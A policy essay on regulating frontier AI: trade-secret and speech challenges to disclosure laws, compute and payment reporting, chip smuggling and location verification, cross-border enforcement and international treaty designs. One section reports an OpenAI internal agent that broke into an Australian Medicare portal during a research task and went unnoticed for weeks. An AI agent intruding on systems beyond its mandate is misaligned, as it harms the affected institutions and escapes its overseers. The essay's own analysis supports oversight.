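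Mass collection can fail the test even if it helps to solve crimes. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of almost everyone's communications for six months to two years. In 2022 it struck down a rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public, but the authorities kept their access. A duty to report every agent payment would face similar objections. Reporting a developer's FLOP total would be easy to justify because the total usually contains no personal data.

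European law sometimes allows more monitoring than American law does. The EU's Travel Rule for crypto, for example, goes further than the American one. In competition cases, EU law lets the European Commission order an inspection of a company's offices without a judge's approval, though the company can challenge the order in court afterward. If the EU gave AI inspectors the same power, they could enter a data center more easily than their American counterparts, but they would have to justify the scope of any records they took.

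## Trade secrets, compelled disclosure and misuse of collected data

A demand for information that satisfies the Fourth Amendment can still fail in court under the Fifth or the First. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and a trade secret can count as property. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Even a demand that complies with all three amendments may be unwise if officials can't protect the data or might use it for something else.

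### xAI's suit against California

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI systems publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 topics the summary must cover. They include where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and when the developer collected it. Developers don't have to publish the data itself or the model's parameters.

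xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A trade secret is valuable only while rivals don't know it, so xAI argues that forced publication takes its property. It also argues that the state is compelling it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok, and that the law is too vague. On the speech claim, it wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule that closely fits it.

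California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, or "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)), which courts protect less strongly. The state also says xAI has not identified any secret it would have to reveal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports the state in the case, compares the summaries to ingredient labels.

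In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. xAI has also published one. These summaries weaken the claim that any disclosure would give away secrets, but they are very general. OpenAI's, for example, names broad groups such as public material and data from partners. The case has therefore not yet tested a demand for detailed disclosure.

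The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The judges appeared skeptical of the company's case (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*), but Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in effect. The appeal concerns only a temporary block on the law, but legal experts worry that the court's reasoning could undo other transparency laws (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

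A more detailed disclosure law would give companies a better case. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) explains that AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets because other protection is weak. Copyright requires a human author, which a model's parameters lack, and patents don't cover abstract ideas. Disclosure can also create a security problem, since someone who knows how a company gathers data can plant manipulated material for it to collect.

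A training run's total FLOP reveals little information of this kind. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish project descriptions with their compute allocation disclosures. Those descriptions could reveal much more, so they are more likely to lead to a successful claim.

### Telling an agency and telling the public

The main precedent on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that pesticide makers gave the Environmental Protection Agency. From 1972 to 1978, federal law required the agency to keep data secret if the company marked it as a trade secret. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data submitted in that period could be a taking. After 1978, the law explicitly allowed the agency to publish health and safety data, so companies that submitted data from then on knew the terms and had no claim.

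The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) applied this reasoning to an Oregon law on drug prices. Drugmakers must report large price increases to a state agency, which can publish their trade secrets only if the public interest requires it. The industry challenged publication as a taking, and the court rejected the claim because companies that sold drugs in Oregon knew the agency might publish. Manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, according to the industry, and the agency had published none of them. When a law exempts trade secrets from publication, someone therefore needs to check the claims, because companies could otherwise hide almost anything.

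Confidential reporting avoids most of the takings problem, because a secret keeps its commercial value as long as only officials see it. The agency also needs an exemption from public-records laws, such as the one SB 53 provides for incident reports. But a government that promises confidentiality and later publishes the information may have to pay compensation, as in *Monsanto*. Musser suggests that lawmakers either avoid promising permanent secrecy or state clearly when an agency may publish. He also recommends using arbitration to settle compensation claims, because an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients that gave companies no way to claim compensation. Companies will probably write less candid reports if the promise of confidentiality is weak.

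AI companies could argue that their situation differs from the Oregon case, because the Ninth Circuit relied partly on the drug industry's long history of regulation, and most AI rules are only a few years old. The Supreme Court may reconsider the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. In June 2026 it asked for the federal government's views on whether to hear the drugmakers' appeal, according to *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026). One question in the appeal is whether companies in highly regulated industries can reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets at all.

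Companies can object to a reporting duty on free-speech grounds even if their reports stay confidential. The drugmakers also challenged the duty to report to the agency, and the Ninth Circuit reviewed that duty under the First Amendment before upholding it. The majority accepted even a requirement to explain price increases. Judge Carlos Bea would have struck down that requirement but agreed that the state could demand figures such as prices and revenue.

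### Figures, opinions and decryption tools

Lu makes a similar distinction for compute. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can make a business disclose information about its products and services if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial and the duty is not too burdensome. Lu expects a customer's name, the amount of compute it used and the date of a training run to pass this test easily.

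A provider that has to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks is giving an opinion, often a poorly informed one because it can't read the customer's encrypted data. Courts might therefore apply a stricter test to the reporting requirement. This is another reason to prefer a purely numerical trigger to the one in the 2024 cloud proposal.

It is less clear how courts would treat the risk assessments that large developers must send to California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is just as contested. California could answer that a risk assessment describes the safety of a product, which makes it more like the drugmakers' explanations.

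Lu also worries about a law that would make cloud companies write software to unlock their customers' data. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone, and Apple argued that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way in before the courts settled the question. Lu thinks a general duty to build such access would be unconstitutional. It would contradict the companies' public promises about privacy and expose a vast amount of data to find the small part that matters.

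This argument is weaker than the one about opinions. The main cases Lu cites involved people who wanted to publish encryption code, and some scholars argue that code that only performs a function isn't speech. A practical objection, which doesn't depend on the First Amendment, is that a customer with something to hide could add its own encryption, while every other customer would be left with weaker security.

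### The privacy objections to the cloud proposal

In *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology supported the aim of the 2024 proposal but argued that part of it conflicted with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act generally forbids cloud companies from giving the government a customer's details without a subpoena or other legal process, but the proposal would have required them to report foreign customers' details without one.

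CDT asked the Commerce Department to drop the duty, limit it to companies outside the Act, or explain how the two fit together. Because an agency can't override an act of Congress with a regulation, the objection could affect any American rule that makes cloud providers report customers' details or chip-hours, even one the Fourth Amendment allows. Congress could fix this by writing an exception into the Act.

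CDT also objected to the amount of data that providers would have to collect and how long they would have to keep it. Providers would have had to check the status of American customers and store the date, time and internet address of every login by a foreign customer. CDT warned that this could conflict with European data-protection law.

An agency normally answers such comments when it issues a final rule, which the department has not done. A rule that applied only to customers renting thousands of chips would address much of the objection, because providers would not need to ask the owner of a small website for a passport.

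### When officials hold the data

A government database of training runs would be worth stealing. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and took companies' earnings reports before publication, which traders used to make at least $4.1 million. A register of runs planned for the next six months could also be useful to traders, and it would help rival companies and foreign spies decide whom to target.

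Governments sometimes use data for purposes they didn't mention when they collected it. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the US census, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Officials could misuse records of AI agents' payments in a similar way.

Officials might also use what they know to put pressure on a company or help its competitors. That risk is greatest when the same government reviews a company's models, buys its services and controls its exports, and when outsiders can't see how it makes decisions.

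### Order 14409

President Trump's executive order 14409 of June 2026 has led to a dispute about secrecy. In it, he told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026), the White House then said it would keep the framework secret.

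Officials have a good case for keeping some of their model testing secret. If they published their tests, developers could train models to pass them. Foreign governments could learn which attacks American agencies worry about, or find a new model's weaknesses before anyone fixed them. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay classified.

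De Mooy objects to keeping the rules secret along with the tests. For decades, American export controls on encryption and computing hardware have used public thresholds, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wants the same for AI, so that a developer can predict whether officials will review its model. She also wants a fixed time limit, written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed and with what result. None of this would reveal how a test works. A public threshold might help a developer stay just below it, but officials could reserve the power to review models below the threshold.

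Participation is voluntary, because an executive order can't create new legal duties for companies on its own. De Mooy suspects that developers take part because refusing would be worse for them. She notes that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days while officials were drafting the framework. That doesn't prove officials used the review to punish anyone. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request for more information, and a secret process makes improper pressure hard to detect.

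The review may also favor some firms. De Mooy reports that about 100 organizations have approved access to models under this process, with no published criteria for choosing them. A short list improves security because fewer people can leak or misuse a dangerous model, but it also gives the listed organizations a commercial advantage. A bank on the list could use a new model to find and repair flaws in its software weeks before a competitor could.

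### Safeguards and what they cost

Each of the usual safeguards answers a different objection, and most of them make violations harder to find.

| Safeguard | Main objection it answers | What officials may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Few fields | Trade secrets and excessive collection | The purpose of a run |
| Separate custody | Theft and political pressure | Patterns across several sets of records |
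| Limits on reuse | Use for other purposes | Evidence of unrelated violations |
| Deletion dates | Long retention | Old activity behind a new incident |
| Logged access | Leaks and favors to particular firms | Very little |
| Court review | Political pressure and intrusive demands | Activity that ends before a judge decides |
| Proofs of compliance | Trade secrets | Anything the proof doesn't cover |

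A notice could contain only the developer's name, the site, the dates and a range for the total FLOP, but officials couldn't use it to tell a weather model from one that writes malicious software. Lu acknowledges that the figures raising the fewest privacy concerns are often not the ones most closely related to danger. If notices left out the parent company, two subsidiaries could each do part of a large run without anyone adding up the parts.

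**Separate custody.** One office could hold customers' names and another their chip-hours, linked only by a code number, so a thief would need to break into both to learn how much computing a customer used. Keeping these records from the officials who award contracts and export licenses would also make them harder to use against a company. However, an export officer looking for smuggled chips might never learn that an AI regulator had a report of a large training run at the address under investigation.

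A law could allow officials to use reports only to enforce the AI rules, with an exception for serious threats to life. Investigators would then have to ignore some evidence of other offenses, such as tax fraud, or obtain it again another way. Legislators could later repeal this limit, as they could with limits on the use of census data.

Deleting records protects people even if the law changes, because nobody can misuse a record that no longer exists. The right deletion date depends on the record. An agency could delete a developer's six-month plan once it has the actual figures, but it should keep the figures for as long as the model is in use. If a provider deleted its customer records after a year and a model caused harm 14 months after training, investigators might be unable to find out who trained it. Deletion should stop while an investigation is open.

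A log of which official opened which file barely reduces the agency's ability to detect violations. It can help investigators find a leaker, though it would not have stopped the Treasury employee who, starting in 2017, leaked thousands of suspicious activity reports to a journalist. Someone outside the agency, such as an inspector general, has to read the log. The log also needs protection because it shows whom officials are investigating.

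A judge could decide whether officials may see training data, learn the name behind a payment or keep a model off the market. Officials would have to state their legal grounds, which would make a purely political demand harder. Courts would have less time to review payments than training runs. At 20,000 payments a day, the research firm's agent could make another 140,000 during a week's delay. A court could therefore permit a short freeze on payments first and hear the owner's objections soon afterward.

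**Proofs of compliance.** A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that it ran a required safety test on the model it released, while keeping the model secret. Creating such a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, which makes it impractical for an entire frontier training run. A simpler method, available now, is for the developer to give an auditor a hash of the model it tested, so the auditor can later check that the released model has the same hash. But the hash would change with every update, and it would not show that the test was any good. Lu also suggests chips that report only how much computing they did and where. None of these methods would reveal an undeclared run.

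## Enforcing the rules across borders

A warrant or a fine is useful only where a government can enforce it. A government can pass laws about what companies do abroad, but it generally can't search a building, seize chips or arrest anyone in another country without that country's consent. Training runs and agents' payments often involve several countries, and each government can enforce its demands for information only against people and property within its reach.

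### One company, four countries

Suppose a developer in Singapore rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model using 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It sells the model in Germany, and its AI agent buys data from a supplier in Kenya. The agent pays in USDC, a dollar stablecoin that the American company Circle issues.

| Government | Its hold on the activity | What it could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The developer is based there | The developer's records, including those about its work abroad |
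| Malaysia | The chips are there | The customer's name and chip-hours, and entry to the building |
| Germany and the EU | The customers are there | Notice of the run and information about the model, backed by fines |
| Kenya | The supplier is there | The supplier's sales records, and the payer's details if a local wallet company has them |
| United States | The chips and the stablecoin issuer are American | Export licenses in some cases, the issuer's records, and a freeze on the tokens |

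Only the EU is likely to learn of the run without asking, because the AI Act requires developers to notify it if they plan to sell such a model there. If the developer sold its model only in Brazil, perhaps no government would receive a notice.

The United States isn't one of the four countries, but it has leverage over both the training and the payment. American export law applies to an American chip even after several resales. Foreign products with a small share of American parts are normally exempt. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule on remote access removes this exemption for advanced chips bound for a forbidden use, even inside a foreign-made server. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might restrict their exports to the United States or make American chips harder for them to buy,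 so Malaysia's government has a reason to police its own data centers.

The payment gives American officials less information than an ordinary dollar transfer would. When one foreign bank sends dollars to another, the money usually passes through an American bank, which keeps records and must obey American sanctions. USDC can move from Singapore to Kenya without passing through a bank. Circle can freeze the tokens, but it may not know who holds them.

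Governments can also give a company contradictory orders. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can demand data that an American cloud company stores abroad, while European law restricts the transfer of personal data on a foreign court's order. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A Chinese developer that received a demand for such data from EU regulators might have to break one law to obey the other.

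### Smuggled chips

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the server maker Supermicro. Gerut (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the case involves about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips in servers. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, that sum would buy 80,000 H100s, over 100 times the number that triggers the remote-access rule.

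According to Fox News, prosecutors allege that Liaw and a colleague had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use, and that the company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. They also allege that the scheme used dummy servers, which could fool an inspector who only counted machines. Supermicro said the alleged conduct violated its policies. One defendant, a citizen of Taiwan, was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

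The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows how much American officials depend on other governments and on suppliers. American officials rarely discuss open investigations, but the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes this one. The Commerce Department began the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month.

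Even so, a Malaysian subsidiary may have kept receiving large shipments of chips for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies breaking any law, and the American authorities have not announced charges against it.

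Chinese companies might not need to smuggle chips, because they can rent them in Southeast Asia and use them remotely. The Chinese company Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer and lent it money through subsidiaries, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspecting the site, having the company attest to the chips' location, or having the chips respond to a signal.

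Signals can work as follows. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. Delaying the reply would make the chip seem farther away, but no one could make it seem closer without copying its key.

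Checking the location of chips would catch a chip that someone had shipped to China, but not a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company was using remotely. It would complement checks on customers but couldn't replace them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least when customers cooperate.

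The Chip Security Act is flexible. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the version that passed a House committee 42–0 in March would not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and would let the Commerce Department waive some requirements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill's audits are "periodic" and need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

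Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defense bill. They also agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of more advanced Nvidia chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

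A separate bill that passed the Senate would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The reward might encourage reports from people American inspectors would probably never meet, such as a warehouse worker in Southeast Asia who saw the unmarked boxes.

### Uneven rules for payments

The Travel Rule works only if the companies at both ends of a transfer take part. If the supplier's wallet company in Kenya has no duty to collect the payer's details, the only record of them may be in Singapore.

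FATF reported in July 2026 that 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question (83 percent) had passed Travel Rule laws, up from 73 percent a year earlier. But 55 of the 91 had not yet issued findings or taken any action against a company under those laws. Of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network, 58 did not answer the survey, and FATF assumes that they have made no progress.

The survey also relies on governments' own accounts. Outside assessors rated 149 jurisdictions on a wider set of preventive measures that includes the Travel Rule, and only 43 met or mostly met the standard. Some of these assessments predate the newest laws, so the gap may be smaller now.

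FATF closely watches a list of jurisdictions with important crypto industries, which together cover about 97 percent of the global market (FATF, 2026). Effective rules in those places would cover most ordinary transfers, but a criminal can choose a company in the remaining 3 percent.

Some offshore exchanges advise customers to hide their location with a virtual private network. In response, about a third of the jurisdictions that license crypto companies also require licenses from some companies based abroad, usually because they serve local customers. If an exchange refuses to get a license, officials can cut it off from local banks or ask app stores to remove its app. These steps can make the exchange less useful to anyone who needs ordinary money, but they don't give officials its customer records.

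### Late notice of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Australian officials said the agent had obtained no personal information, and a minister said the data was not particularly sensitive.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and texts that the government gave to parliament.

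| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | Nobody appears to have noticed the breach until OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | The agency that runs Medicare knew but had not told the prime minister's office |

OpenAI sent its notice to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours.

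Australia already requires companies to disclose some intrusions within 72 hours. If OpenAI had faced the same deadline from August 12, the 92-day delay would have shrunk to about 66 days. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government was also investigating why its own systems had missed the breach.

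OpenAI's other legal duties would not have required it to notify Australia. Incident reports under California's SB 53 go to California, not to the country where the damage occurred, and this breach probably did not qualify because it injured nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that notifying it was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

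The Australian government plans to introduce an AI law in 2027. It would create a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Officials are also considering making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm.

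Australia has some power over OpenAI, an American developer, because the company sells there and has a partnership to build a large data center that needs government clearance. Using that power could cause friction with the United States. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that Australia's earlier rules for technology companies had already angered the Trump administration.

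### A draft agreement to stop large runs

Some researchers think separate national rules can't work for the most dangerous AI and propose one international system. The strictest detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards AI much smarter than people as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of such AI, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe.

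The November 2025 draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The run in Malaysia would be 18 times the limit, and even DeepSeek's V3 would be more than three times the limit.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored facility. Owners of larger clusters would have to declare them and move the chips to such a facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that could lead to superhuman AI.

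At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations. But they could secretly complete a run of 10²² operations, which needs approval, in 18 days. Twenty such clusters working together could in principle reach 10²⁴ in about three months, though slow connections between them would lengthen that.

A hidden group of 16 chips uses only about 22 kilowatts, far too little to find by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on policing known sites than on finding hidden ones. The MIRI draft includes more ways to find hidden sites than most, such as whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, but its low limit also makes the search harder.

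Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information and imposing costs on industry. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could be extinction. A reader who thinks that risk is very low has little reason to accept them. The draft agreement also depends on political support that they admit does not exist yet.

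### Declaring runs without stopping them

An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defense and foreign policy, examines a much narrower agreement. The United States and China would each have to declare training runs above a certain size in advance and allow them to be monitored. Both could keep building more capable models.

Developers, cloud companies and data center operators would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving evidence. A joint office would compare these with lists of each country's chips and could ask for limited access to a site if something didn't match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens next.

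Each side would get a warning of what the other was about to build. This warning has some value if both expect the race to continue and neither expects a small lead to last. If one side thinks it can win a permanent advantage, it has good reason to hide its plans. The article assumes a shared interest in warning without arguing for it.

It mainly argues that better verification exposes more secrets. To confirm the size of a declared run, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can gather computing power, where its weak points are and which sites do military work. Even a series of totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI.

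If the two sides share less information to protect these secrets, each becomes less certain that the other is complying. Politicians who oppose the agreement can then cite this doubt to demand more inspections, which would expose more secrets.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have needed to visit some sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

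Monitoring AI could lead to the same dispute. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per site, monitoring the world's large data centers could produce more false alarms than the number of inspections either side proposed in 1963. Yet the narrower treaty stopped its signatories from testing in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect the tests from outside. An AI agreement could also begin with the largest data centers, which satellites can find, and leave out clusters that only intrusive searches would reveal.

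Enforcement also depends on how well inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden work. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, which is one reason the treaty against biological weapons still has no standing inspection system. An AI data center is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can be used for both permitted and forbidden work.

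Inspection equipment could be designed to reveal only whether a site complied, and to let the inspected country check what data left the building. Cankaya and colleagues proposed a traffic device meant to do this. According to the article, it is unproven that any such system could withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful that states could eventually verify compliance while protecting secrets.

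AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods are enough. Inspectors would work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware. This answers doubts about detection well, but not the objection that monitoring could expose secrets, since a foreign inspector who works in a laboratory every day could learn more than a meter would reveal. Moving military work to separate sites would help, but someone would then have to check that no one was training undeclared models there.

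### What each approach needs from China

Governments could begin with something less ambitious than either design.

| Approach | What it needs from China | What it would mainly miss |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | An end to its own large runs, and inspectors at its sites | Small hidden clusters |
| Advance declaration | Notice of its runs, lists of chips and some access | Capable models that need little compute |
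| Chip supply controls | Nothing for chips made abroad, but access to its factories for its own | Chips already sold |
| Mutual recognition | Reports that other governments can trust | Models that developers use only internally |
| Market access | Reports from Chinese companies that sell abroad | Companies that don't |
| A few states first | Nothing at the start | Runs in China |

Controlling the supply of new chips is promising because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Officials could track each chip from the factory, which works equally well for groups of 16 chips or 16,000. But tracking can't find chips already in use, and Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million leading chips to owners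 in China. China also makes its own AI chips.

The United States could try to hold back Chinese chipmaking by restricting equipment, as the Match Act would, but that would give China less reason to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace bans on whole countries with narrower limits in return for being able to verify how exported chips were used. China would get better chips, and American companies would get more customers.

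Under mutual recognition, a government would accept a report that a developer had already filed with another government. The developer in Singapore could then file one notice for several markets, provided the governments counted operations in the same way. China has some of what this requires. The Carnegie Endowment describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing that regulators built over four years without greatly slowing innovation. However, China's registration rules mainly cover services for the public, so they may miss a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research. Foreign governments would also want some way to check Chinese reports, which raises the problem of secrets again.

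Governments can use market access to enforce reporting rules without Beijing's agreement. The EU, for example, can bar a company from selling a model until it files a report, so a Chinese company that wants European customers has to comply. This has little effect on a company that sells only at home. It is also weaker against models that anyone can download, because copies may remain available after the developer leaves the market.

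Finally, a few states could start without China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In a commentary in *America First*, mtslive doubts that China would overtake the United States and asks whether the United States could slow down by itself. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, instead urged the two countries to use their September 2026 meeting to begin to gain time for safety work.

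The fear of falling behind is a serious objection to a pause but a weak objection to reporting, because a developer can prepare a notice of a training run in a few hours. The United States, the EU and the main chipmaking countries could therefore require these notices without giving China much of an advantage. They would learn little about Chinese runs, but they could settle the definitions and show that officials can keep the reports secure before asking China to join.

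Incident reporting may be the easiest part of the system to include China in from the start. A government that tells another about a break-in by an AI agent doesn't have to reveal how many chips it has or what it plans to train. AI agents from either country could harm the other's government agencies, so both countries would benefit from a fixed deadline for sending notices and a contact address that someone checks day and night.
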